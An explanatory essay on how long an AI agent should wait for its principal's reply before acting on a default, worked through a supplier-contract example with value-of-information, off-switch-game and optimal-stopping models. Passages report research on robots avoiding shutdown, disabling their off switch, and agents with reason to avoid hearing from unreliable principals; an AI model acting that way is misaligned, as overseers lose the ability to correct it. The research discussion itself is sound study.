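# Waiting for a Human Reply or Acting on a Default

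## The decision an agent faces when a question goes unanswered

An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf, for example by editing files, placing orders, booking travel or writing to suppliers. The person or organisation it works for is its principal. Instructions rarely cover everything, so partway through a task an agent may need something only the principal can supply, such as a preference, a spending limit or approval. It can send a question, but the principal may be asleep, in a meeting or busy answering a different agent, and may never open the message. So the agent has to decide whether to ask, how long to wait for an answer, and what to do if none comes.

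Reply time is the time between sending a question and receiving the answer. Silence is the absence of any reply up to a given moment, whatever its cause, so a principal who has read the message and is thinking it over is as silent as one whose phone is off. Something usually gets worse while a decision stays open, such as a price rising or a colleague sitting idle, and the wait cost is the loss per unit of time. The default is what the agent does if no reply has come. It can be to act, to refrain, to take a provisional step that the agent can later undo, or to pass the question to someone else. The timeout is when the agent stops waiting and takes the default. If the agent's designers never thought about a timeout, the agent keeps waiting and the losses accumulate.

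### The supplier contract

Suppose a software assistant can renew its principal's contract with a supplier. Renewing is worth 10 if the principal wants it and −20 if not, and the assistant puts the probability that the principal wants it at 0.7. Letting the contract lapse is worth 0, and each hour without a decision subtracts 1. The units could be hundreds of dollars, since only the proportions matter.

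The expected value of an action is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Renewing at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, slightly better than the 0 from refraining, so an assistant with no way to ask should renew.

Now suppose the assistant could get a truthful answer instantly. It would renew on a yes, for 10, and refrain on a no, for 0, so its expected value would be 0.7 × 10 = 7. The value of a reply is the expected gain from deciding with the principal's answer instead of taking the default, here 7 − 1 = 6. All of that gain comes from the 30% of cases in which a no prevents a loss of 20 (0.3 × 20 = 6). If the answer takes two hours, the expected value falls to 7 − 2 = 5. If it takes six hours, the expected value is 1, the same as renewing at once, and with any slower answer the assistant would have done better not to ask.

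These numbers are invented, and in practice the 0.7 would be the hardest to obtain. It is an estimate of what the principal would like, which is separate from whether the assistant has permission to renew. The principal gives consent through an act or an omission, and private approval is not enough, so an assistant could be 99% sure that its principal would approve and still have no authority to sign.

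### Four policies

An agent in this position can follow one of four basic policies: act without asking, ask and wait indefinitely, ask and act after a timeout, or ask and keep working.

Acting without asking causes no delay and interrupts nobody. In the contract case it yields 1 on average, but with a 30% chance of losing 20 on something the principal could have stopped with a one-word reply. Refraining without asking has a 70% chance of forgoing a renewal that the principal wanted.

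Asking and waiting indefinitely is a common design, and it rules out the unwanted renewal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its developer documentation that a request for permission or a clarifying question pauses the agent until the surrounding application returns a response. But the loss from waiting has no upper limit. If the principal is out of reach for two days, the expected result for the contract is 7 − 48 = −41, far worse than a guess. Some software can hold a task for much longer. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, gives "months or years" as the typical wait for one kind of approval. The agent need not keep running during that time, which saves computing costs but still leaves the supplier without an answer.

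A timeout limits the loss from waiting. Suppose the assistant asks, waits four hours and then renews. If no answer comes, and the silence is no evidence of what the principal wants, the assistant ends with 1 − 4 = −3, which is worse than if it had renewed at the start. A timeout can also cut off a principal who was about to answer. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (July 2026), a programmer's account, describes Anthropic's coding agent offering a choice of approaches, then picking one itself and continuing to work when the programmer, still thinking, had not answered within 60 seconds. Anthropic has since made the timeout optional and off by default.

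The fourth policy is to send the question and carry on with whatever does not depend on the answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give the example of a purchasing agent that does not know the longest delivery time its manager will accept. It can still extract suppliers' prices and work out total costs while it waits for a reply. The contract assistant could likewise draft the renewal papers. The agent may have to discard this work if it turns out to depend on the answer. The work also does not stop the losses from delaying the contract decision, and when it runs out the assistant must again choose between waiting and taking a default. Wang and colleagues show that, under some conditions, an agent with other work left should send its question immediately, while an otherwise identical agent with none left should first look for the answer in old records. The busy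 agent gives up little by waiting, since it has to do the remaining work anyway, whereas a search would take time away from that work.

An agent needs to estimate how soon an answer is likely to choose a timeout well. The reply rate is the chance per unit of time that a reply arrives, given that none has come yet. In the model that Wang and colleagues use, time runs in periods and the person is available in each one with a fixed probability. If that probability is one half, a lone question will wait two more periods on average, no matter how long it has already waited. Real reply rates vary over time. A principal who has not answered by the end of the working day will probably not answer before morning, so the rate drops to almost nothing overnight and then recovers.

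The other idea the agent needs is optimal stopping, the mathematics of repeatedly deciding whether to stop or accept a further penalty to continue. The purchasing agent's search through old orders is a small example. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the missing specification, and that each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. The chance for the next search falls to about 21% after one failure and about 14% after two, because each failure makes it more likely that the specification isn't there. At some point the agent should give up and ask the manager. Wang and colleagues calculate when, for different interruption penalties. They assume that the manager is available half the time, and set the other penalties at 0.1 for each search, 1 for each period of delay and 1 to the manager for answering. If the interruption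 penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once. At 3 it should ask after one failed search, and at 8 after three. Waiting for a reply is the same kind of problem. Each further hour carries a penalty of 1 for the contract assistant and some chance of an answer worth 6, and the assistant should stop waiting when that chance no longer justifies the hour.

### From asking to waiting

The calculation originally left out waiting. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment, depending on which option had the highest expected value. If the only options are acting and not acting, the program should act when the probability is above the point at which both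 have the same expected value. For the contract, renewing has an expected value of 10p − 20(1 − p), where p is the probability that the principal wants it. This is zero at p = 2/3, just below the assistant's estimate of 0.7.

When the assistant can also ask, there are two thresholds. Suppose every answer to the contract question took exactly two hours. Asking would then be worth 10p − 2. The assistant should refrain if p is below 0.2, ask if p is between 0.2 and 0.9, and renew without asking if p is above 0.9. An estimate of 0.7, which barely justified acting when the assistant could not ask, is now well inside the range for asking.

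Horvitz assigned one fixed value to asking a user who wanted the service and another to asking one who didn't. The formula had no term for an answer that came late or never. When a user ignored a question from the program, LookOut, it waited for a time that depended on the estimated probability that the user wanted the service, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared without acting. If it heard the user say "hmmm", it stayed longer. Taking no action by default did little harm, because a user who wanted the calendar after all could click an icon to bring it up.

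Three years later, researchers added late and missing replies to the mathematics in work on adjustable autonomy, in which agents hand decisions to people and sometimes take them back. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) included a wait cost and the probability of a reply at each moment. They did this after an early version of their own office assistants had left colleagues waiting in meeting rooms because the assistants had not received an answer.

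Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, studied deferring because of a different worry, whether a capable machine would let people overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that a robot unsure of a person's wishes can do better by announcing its plan and waiting, in a game where waiting carries no penalty and a response always comes. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extended the idea to many steps and allowed a penalty for asking. At each step the agent chooses whether to act or ask, while the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. If the agent asks and the human has chosen to trust, the agent's proposed action goes ahead. This is a reasonable model of a supervisor who has decided to let things run, but it fits less well when the supervisor has gone home, because a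 person who is away cannot oversee and is therefore treated as trusting the agent.

### Longer runs and a shared principal

LookOut's user was sitting at the screen when the question appeared, and users often still are. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code works for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping, so the person who started it is probably still there. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Claude Code also asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so questions are most frequent on the jobs a user is most likely to have walked away from.

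The decision also depends on why the agent stopped. Anthropic reports that when Claude Code stops itself, 35% of the time it is to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% of the time it is to get approval before an action. When the agent is offering a choice, it can easily default to the approach it thinks best, and a mistake usually means some rework. When it is waiting for approval, it must decide whether it is allowed to act without a reply, and a good guess about the user's preferences doesn't settle that.

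In many deployments, nobody is expected to be watching. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that the systems in 15 of its 20 case studies could run asynchronously, with some handling requests in hourly or overnight batches. An agent that has a question at two in the morning almost certainly won't get a reply for several hours, and it can predict this.

One person may also be answering for several agents. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work, and found that more than 10% of users had three or more agents running at once at some point in a week. Among OpenAI's own staff, 28.6% had five or more. Those employees have no usage limits and are not typical; about two thirds of users outside the company never ran two at once. The heaviest users inside it ran about 71 hours of agent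 work in an average day, equivalent to roughly three agents running around the clock, including while the user slept. When Johnston and colleagues measured running time, they left out every gap of more than half an hour, reasoning that most such gaps were Codex waiting for its user.

Agents that share a principal face longer waits, even when the principal is diligent. If two tasks are each blocked by a question, and the manager is available half the time and handles one question per period, the manager should answer the more urgent question first in the model of Wang and colleagues. The other question then waits two extra periods on average. The second agent's reply rate has fallen because of the first agent's question, and the delay was avoidable if the first agent could have found its answer in the files.

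## Whether to ask at all

A correct reply about the supplier contract is worth 6 and each hour of waiting subtracts 1, so an assistant that will wait until the reply arrives should ask only if the expected wait is under six hours.

Each hour of waiting reduces the value of asking by the same amount, so only the average wait matters. Asking is worth 2 whether the principal always replies after five hours or replies after one hour half the time and after nine hours the other half. A small chance of a very long wait can make asking not worthwhile, even when the principal usually answers quickly. If the principal replies in half an hour nine times out of ten and is otherwise away for three days, the average wait is about 7.7 hours, and the assistant should renew without asking.

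### The value of a question

Decision theorists worked out the general form of this calculation in the 1960s and called it the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use it to decide when an agent built on a language model should question its user. Let b stand for the agent's beliefs about what the principal wants, and V(b) for the expected value of the best action under those beliefs. An answer y would change the beliefs to b_y. The value of asking a question q is then

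VoI(q) = Σ P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b),

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The agent should ask if the result is greater than the penalty for asking. For the contract, the sum is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 and V(b) is 1, which gives 6 again.

Whether to ask depends on the stakes as well as the agent's confidence. If an unwanted renewal lost 2 instead of 20, the assistant would still be 70% sure, but a reply would be worth only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, or 36 minutes of waiting. A common shortcut is to ask whenever confidence falls below a fixed level, such as 80%, which would make the assistant ask about both contracts regardless of the wait.

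Dong and colleagues compared their rule with such thresholds. Their agent used a language model to assign probabilities to what the user might want, simulate answers to several candidate questions, and estimate how much each question would improve the final choice. One test was a guessing game that mixed animals, worth 1 point for a correct guess, with medical diagnoses, worth 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the agent scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best-tuned confidence threshold. Across all tasks, including flight recommendation and online shopping, it matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons.

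The calculation also has to include what happens after a mistake. Suppose the principal would check the renewal as soon as it went through, and could cancel an unwanted one for a fee of 4. Renewing first would then be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 4 = 5.8, more than the 5 from asking a question that takes two hours to answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into an agent called REVOIR. On a household planning task, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions in that task, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. On a question-answering task where users could correct the agent afterwards, REVOIR often found no benefit in asking first. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt in this way, and they asked less as their reasoning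 effort went up.

In these experiments, a simulated user supplied each answer or correction on the next turn. A principal who doesn't look at the contract for a month won't correct any mistakes in time, and some mistakes can't be undone.

### A principal who makes mistakes

The principal's answer has always been right so far in this example, but people misread questions or forget what they agreed to last year. Suppose the principal gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not the renewal is a good idea, and the assistant follows the answer it gets. Correct approvals contribute 0.7 × (1 − e) × 10, and mistaken approvals contribute −0.3 × e × 20. The total is 7 − 13e, so the value of a reply falls from 6 to 6 − 13e. At e = 0.1 the value is 4.7, and the longest expected wait worth accepting is 4.7 hours. The value of a reply reaches zero at e = 6/13, or about 0.46.

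If the principal is even less reliable, following their answer has a lower expected value than renewing regardless. By this measure, an assistant that must obey a no would do better not to ask. This result is uncomfortable because it gives an agent that rates its principal as unreliable a reason to avoid hearing from them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a related finding by Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell. When people are not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on its own inferences about their preferences can serve them better than one that follows instructions literally, provided it has a good model of them. This finding concerns only results, not who has the authority to decide.

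### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the decision to defer as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it, but both have the same goal, which is to get the best result for the human. The robot moves first and has three options:

1. It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U.
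2. It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
3. It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets the robot go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets an action of value U go ahead. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0},

where E stands for the expected value. A perfectly rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. The formula then becomes

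Δ = min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]}.

The first quantity in the braces is what waiting adds over switching off, and the second is what it adds over acting. For the contract, these are 0.7 × 10 = 7 and 0.3 × 20 = 6. The value of a reply is the smaller of the two, 6.

Neither quantity can be negative, so with a rational human the robot never loses by waiting. It gains if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, and the gain depends on how uncertain it is. If the assistant were 95% sure the principal wanted the renewal, a reply would be worth 1, and at 99% it would be worth 0.2. The value is highest, at about 6.7, when the probability is two thirds and the assistant would be indifferent between renewing and not renewing without a reply.

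The gain also depends on the human's choice having something to do with U. If the principal approved requests by tossing a coin, asking about the contract would be worth half of 1, and the assistant would do better to renew. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues separate the two influences for the case where the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ²:

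Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and π′(U) measures how sharply the human's willingness to approve rises as the action gets better. The term with μ is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it at random, regardless of the action's value. The term with σ² offsets that loss, and it is large when the robot is very uncertain and the human's decisions track the action's value.

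In the version with a fallible human, the human errs more often when less is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 5, the principal would wrongly refuse a good renewal about 12% of the time but wrongly approve a bad one only about 2% of the time. A reply would be worth about 5.1, compared with 4.7 from a principal who errs 10% of the time in both directions. Their example of a human who shouldn't have the final say is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car has a clear objective, and the toddler's use of an off switch would give almost no information about whether the car was pursuing it.

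Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot becomes less useful if its designer tries to make it defer more by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. In their simulations, the average value was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from excess uncertainty grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from.

### Putting a price on the wait

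The human in the off-switch game replies immediately, and asking carries no penalty. A robot that is 99% sure therefore loses nothing by waiting, which makes the result attractive for safety. If each hour of waiting reduces the payoff by c and the expected reply time is T hours, the gain from waiting falls from Δ to Δ − cT. At 99% confidence, the contract assistant should wait no more than 12 minutes for a reply, compared with six hours at 70%. If waiting reduces the payoff at all, a sufficiently confident agent will act without asking.

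*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) makes this point about assistance games, the family of models that includes the off-switch game. (CIRL is an older name for these games, and a corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or switch it off.) Freedman and Gleave count the human's time and effort against asking, along with the robot's wait while the human deliberates. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug would make few unwanted moves, but it would be so demanding that it would be practically useless. The best policy therefore usually has the robot take some actions without asking, even when it is uncertain of their value. Freedman and Gleave argue that such a robot may still be reasonably safe, since it continues to value feedback and shuts down when told to.

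They also looked at games with many rounds. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down. The robot learns that this action is bad, but shutting down would forfeit the chance to try the other one, so its best move is to skip the round and stay on. Letting the human tell the robot to hold off without shutting down solves the problem. A shutdown order then means that no remaining action is worth taking, so the robot has no reason to ignore it. The contract assistant needs a similar range of answers, because a principal may want to say "not yet".

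### Other kinds of human, and hidden information

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumptions that the robot's beliefs form a bell curve and that human errors follow a particular formula. They treat an irrational person as a rational one who, with some probability, has exactly the opposite preferences. The robot then needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. The expected value of waiting is

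P(good) × P(human right | good) × gain − P(bad) × P(human wrong | bad) × loss.

(In the theorem as printed, the last term uses the probability that the human is right. The proof correctly uses the probability of an error.) If the error rate is e in both cases, this gives the 7 − 13e from before.

The formula is more useful when the two error rates differ. A principal who approves every request lets through every renewal, good or bad. Asking that principal is worth 7 − 6 = 1, the same as renewing at once, so the reply is worth nothing and waiting for it wastes time. If the principal catches half of the bad renewals and still approves all the good ones, a reply is worth 3. If an overcautious principal stops every bad renewal but also refuses half of the good ones, a reply is worth 2.5.

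Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, objected that it is counterintuitive to model a fallible person as someone trying to get the worst result. They also wanted the robot to learn the human's preferences from data. In their version, the human first sends the robot a set of comparisons, for example that a risotto with one amount of butter is better than one with another. The robot estimates the human's preferences from these and then acts, does nothing or defers to the human.

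In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of the preferences never deferred. Benavoli and colleagues note that an ordinary neural network, with no measure of its own uncertainty, would have the same flaw. A contract assistant would make this mistake if it treated a 70% chance that the principal wants to renew as a certainty, because it would then calculate that a reply had no value. Benavoli and colleagues also proved that if sending messages carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human.

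In all of these games the human knows everything relevant about the proposed action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied what happens when each side knows something the other doesn't. In one example, a person wants to delete some files and an assistant has code that might do it. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

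| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best response is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the person answers as before and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So asking is not always best, even when it carries no penalty and a perfectly rational person replies immediately.

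If the assistant could include the type of code in its question, asking every time would be worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. That is better than running legacy code without asking, but only by 0.5 each time the code is legacy, so even a modest penalty for waiting would cancel the benefit.

Giving the assistant more possible messages can reduce how often it should ask. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which one extra possible message changes the assistant's best policy from always asking to almost never asking. The extra message never lowers the best achievable result, but achieving that result may involve acting alone more often. Giving the human more information can have the same effect. In another version of the file example, the assistant should ask about both types of code when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. When the person sees the whole number, the assistant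 should ask about only one type, and the average result improves from 1 to 4/3.

An agent may also know about a danger that its principal cannot see. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that detects a broken shelf bracket. Taking an item from the shelf would be worth −840 to the floor operator if the bracket is broken and 430 if it is sound. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she expects the retrieval to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. If she ignores what the robot's question implies and relies on this estimate, she will approve. Asking would then lower the payoff by 100 and change nothing else, so the robot goes ahead and the stack probably falls.

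The outcome is different if both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator can then infer from the question that the bracket is broken, and she stops the retrieval. The robot isn't sure that this operator would object to the damage, but asking is worthwhile if the probability that she would object is above 100/840, or about 12%. Tong concludes that questions should be credible, or rare enough to be informative. For the contract assistant, this means explaining why it is asking. If it asks only "Shall I renew?", a principal may say yes out of routine, even though they would have refused if they had known that the supplier had doubled its prices.

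### Looking for evidence before asking

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it could, and then decide. But when an office assistant finds things out on its own, this is usually harmless and often considerate. For example, the purchasing agent in Wang and colleagues' model searches old orders before asking its manager.

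Suppose an answer about the contract would take two hours, so asking at once is worth 5. The assistant could first spend half an hour reading an old email thread that points to the right decision 95% of the time. A favourable thread would raise the probability that the principal wants the renewal from 70% to about 98%, and the assistant could renew without asking. An unfavourable thread would lower it to about 11%, and the assistant could let the contract lapse. After subtracting the half hour, reading first is worth 0.7 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.05 × 20 − 0.5 = 5.85. If the thread were right only 80% of the time, reading first would be worth about 4.5, and the assistant should ask immediately.

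When evidence arrives in small pieces, the agent has to decide after each piece whether to continue. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) models this as a "junior" language model working on a problem for up to T steps. After each step, the junior updates B, the probability that its finished answer will be correct. It then either continues or escalates, handing the problem to a "senior" model. The penalties are κ for each further step, γ for escalating, and L for a wrong final answer. The senior is right with probability q, so the expected penalty for escalating is γ + (1 − q)L.

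The simplest rule compares escalating now with finishing alone. Finishing alone from step t costs (T − t)κ for the remaining steps plus (1 − B)L for a possible error. The junior should therefore escalate if

B < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

It escalates more readily if the senior is reliable, mistakes are expensive or a lot of work remains. But this rule leaves out the option of working a little longer and then deciding. To include it, Shaikh uses dynamic programming, which solves a sequence of decisions by starting from the last one. At the final step the junior must answer or escalate, and the lowest expected cost is

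V_T(B) = min{γ + (1 − q)L, (1 − B)L}.

At every earlier step, it compares escalating with paying for one more step and then choosing well:

V_t(B) = min{γ + (1 − q)L, κ + E[V_{t+1}(B_{t+1})]}.

At each step, the junior should escalate if B is below a threshold, which is found by working backwards. The extra step has value even though the junior expects no change in B on average, because the junior may learn that the work is going well and there is no need to escalate, or that it is going badly.

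In Shaikh's simulation, the dynamic program was more accurate than the simple rule and escalated fewer problems. The junior was right 60% of the time and the senior 90%, with 40 steps, L = 1, κ = 0.002 and γ = 0.15. The simple rule set its first threshold at about 0.83, well above the junior's starting estimate of 0.6, and escalated 62% of problems at the first step. It reached 93.4% accuracy at a cost of 0.129 per problem, not counting errors. The dynamic program kept its threshold between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, then raised it to 0.75. It escalated 40% of problems and reached 96.0% accuracy at a cost of 0.111. The program beat the senior working alone only because the simulated senior was equally reliable on easy and hard problems, which Shaikh acknowledges is unrealistic.

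Both rules depend on B being accurate. Shaikh proves that under the simple rule, the average extra loss from an inaccurate estimate is at most L times the average error in B. In another simulation, some failing problems produced the same signals as successful ones. When 30% of them did, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the junior escalated less often even though it needed more help. The contract assistant could make the same mistake. If it were 95% confident when the evidence supported only 70%, it would value a reply at 1 and would not wait two hours for one. It would renew for an expected value of 1 when asking would have yielded 5.

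Shaikh also tested escalation on 257 programming tasks with two real models, a smaller one that solved 62.3% of the tasks on its own and a larger one that solved 80.9%. The smaller model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer. Accuracy rose to 74.7%, and total computation was slightly lower than when the smaller model worked alone, because the smaller model abandoned many failing attempts early. This test used a single fixed threshold, so it supports escalating partway through but doesn't show that the dynamic program is better in practice.

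### What these models leave out about time

Applying Shaikh's model to a human principal would mean including the interruption and the expected wait in γ. But γ is a constant, and the burden of asking a person depends on when the question arrives. Suppose the principal answers promptly until five o'clock and then not until nine the next morning. An assistant that starts an hour of reading at half past four will be ready to ask at half past five, then wait fifteen and a half hours for an answer worth at most 6. It should have asked before it started reading, and it could have read while it waited.

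The off-switch games have no such delay, and the human always responds, so the robot cannot learn from silence and has no default to take. Overman and Bayati show that their model reduces to the off-switch game if, among other conditions, the human always chooses to oversee.

The models also give an answer the same value whenever it arrives, apart from any penalty for waiting. But if the supplier's offer expires at noon, a yes at five past is worth nothing, even if the penalty for each earlier hour was small. The models also assume that an agent that has asked or escalated cannot reverse that decision. The six-hour limit for the contract likewise assumes that the assistant will wait until the reply arrives. With a timeout, a question can be worth sending even if the average wait is much longer than six hours.

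## How long to wait when reply times are known

The principal in the earlier example replies in half an hour nine times out of ten and is otherwise away for three days. The contract assistant could ask, wait half an hour, and renew if no reply has come. A reply is worth 6 and has a 90% chance of arriving in that time. After subtracting 0.5 for the half-hour wait, asking gains 0.9 × 6 − 0.5 = 4.9 compared with renewing at once.

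The best timeout depends on how the reply rate changes during the wait. Suppose for now that the assistant knows how it changes, and that a slow answer is as likely to be a yes as a fast one. Silence then doesn't change the 70% estimate, so renewing is still the best default.

### The stopping rule

Suppose the assistant has waited t hours without a reply and is deciding whether to wait a moment longer. Let h(t) be the reply rate, v the value of a reply and c the wait cost. Over a short interval dt, the chance of a reply is h(t) × dt, and the interval subtracts c × dt. Waiting is worthwhile if

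h(t) × v > c.

For the contract, v is 6 and c is 1, so the assistant should keep waiting while the reply rate is above 1/6 per hour, or about a 1 in 360 chance of a reply each minute. The hours it has already lost don't appear in the rule because it can't recover them.

To compare whole timeouts, let G(T) be the gain from asking and waiting up to T hours, compared with taking the default at once:

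G(T) = v × P(reply by T) − c × E[time spent waiting].

The time spent waiting is the reply time or T, whichever is shorter. The slope of G at T is the probability that no reply has arrived by T, multiplied by (h(T) × v − c). G therefore rises while the reply rate h(T) is above c/v and falls while it is below. The best timeout is either where the rate falls from above c/v to below it, or at one of the two extremes, zero or no timeout.

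Mandelbaum and Shimkin (2000), in *A model for rational abandonments from invisible queues*, derived the same condition for callers on hold deciding when to hang up. Morton (2008), in *A Note on Walking Versus Waiting*, derived it for a traveller who can wait for a bus or start walking. For the traveller, v is the time that riding saves over walking.

### Constant, falling and rising reply rates

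If the reply rate is constant, the comparison gives the same result at every moment. An average reply time of 4 hours means a rate of 1/4 per hour, which is above 1/6, so the assistant should wait until the reply comes, for an expected net gain of 6 − 4 = 2. Ten hours of silence would not change this, since the expected remaining wait would still be 4 hours. If the average is 8 hours, the rate is 1/8 per hour and waiting for the reply would lose 2 on average, so the assistant should not wait. Waiting for a limited time is never the best choice, because it gives up part of the gain in the first case and incurs part of the loss in the second.

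A falling reply rate does produce a definite timeout. The rate can fall because people tend to answer a message soon after they see it, and an unanswered message sinks beneath newer ones. Suppose the reply rate after t hours is 2/(t + 4) per hour. It starts at 1/2 and reaches 1/6 after eight hours, when the assistant should stop waiting. The average reply time is again 4 hours, so waiting without a timeout would still gain 2, but the eight-hour timeout gains 2.67. One principal in nine will not have answered by then, and their replies would take another 12 hours on average. Morton's traveller faces a falling rate after reaching the stop a minute late for a bus that sometimes runs up to five minutes behind schedule, because if the bus doesn't come in the next few minutes, it has probably gone.

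The rate rises if the principal is sure to go through their messages once in the next ten hours, at a time the assistant can't predict. After t hours, the rate is 1/(10 − t), so it starts at 1/10 and passes 1/6 after four hours. A four-hour timeout is the worst one possible, because the assistant would wait while a reply was unlikely and give up just as one became likely. The choice is between waiting to the end, which gains 6 − 5 = 1, and not waiting.

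If the principal might take up to sixteen hours, the average wait is 8 hours and the assistant should renew at once. But an assistant that had mistakenly waited six hours should keep waiting, because the expected remaining wait would be only 5 hours. Morton's general result is that when an arrival is equally likely at any time in a known interval, the traveller should wait if the interval is shorter than twice v/c, which is 12 hours for the contract, and otherwise set off immediately.

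The table shows what asking gains compared with renewing at once.

| Reply pattern | 4-hour timeout | 8-hour timeout | No timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, average 4 hours | 1.26 | 1.73 | 2 |
| Constant rate, average 8 hours | −0.79 | −1.26 | −2 |
| Falling rate, average 4 hours | 2.5 | 2.67 | 2 |
| Rising rate, reply within 10 hours | −0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Rising rate, reply within 16 hours | −2 | −3 | −2 |

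Two principals with the same average reply time can therefore call for different timeouts, and an agent that records only the average can't tell them apart.

Mandelbaum and Shimkin met this problem when trying to explain why callers hang up. In a standard model of a call centre, the rate at which a waiting caller reaches an operator never falls during the wait, so a rational caller would either hang up at once or hold until someone answered. Real callers often give up partway. Mandelbaum and Shimkin cite AT&T studies in which 44% of callers abandoned a 15-second wait and 69% a 30-second one. To account for this, they added a chance that the system has lost the call and nobody will ever answer. The rate can then rise at first, but it eventually falls as the caller increasingly suspects that the call is lost. If the rate crosses c/v twice, the caller should compare hanging up at once with waiting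 until the second crossing.

### A reply rate that drops and recovers

Looking only one moment ahead can make an assistant stop too early. Suppose the principal replies at a constant rate of 1/4 per hour, except during an hour's lunch at noon, when the rate is zero. At noon there is no chance of a reply in the next minute, so an assistant that checks the rule minute by minute will stop and renew. But waiting through lunch subtracts 1 and returns the assistant to a position worth 2. The assistant should wait through any break shorter than two hours, but renew at five o'clock if the principal will be away overnight for sixteen hours.

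The full test compares stopping now with every later timeout. Shimkin and Mandelbaum (2004), in *Rational Abandonment from Tele-Queues*, call the simpler rule myopic because it stops at the first peak in expected value and can miss a higher one. They think the rule may still describe callers well, since people on hold tend to decide from moment to moment and may know little about how long waits last.

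A one-step rule works better when progress is steady. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013; first presented in 1991) describes one used in Protos, an experimental program that decided how long to calculate before recommending a medical treatment. In each cycle, Protos estimated how much another increment of calculation would improve the decision, subtracted the loss from delay, and stopped if the result was zero or less.

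In one case, a patient had either a life-threatening breathing problem that needed dangerous treatment or a minor reaction. Protos stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against the treatment, which the full calculation later supported. When Horvitz and Rutledge reduced the loss from delay, Protos continued for 40 seconds and proved that more calculation could not change the recommendation. Protos worked on the most important parts of the problem first, so later calculation usually added less. Human reply rates don't follow such an order, so an assistant that can see the principal's calendar should use it to decide how long to wait.

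### Deadlines and accelerating wait costs

Suppose the supplier's offer expires in four hours and the contract lapses if the assistant hasn't renewed by then. If the assistant has heard nothing, it should renew just before the deadline. If the reply rate is constant and replies take four hours on average, the deadline reduces the gain from asking from 2 to 1.26. Asking is still worthwhile in this case, however short the deadline, because each moment of waiting is worthwhile on its own.

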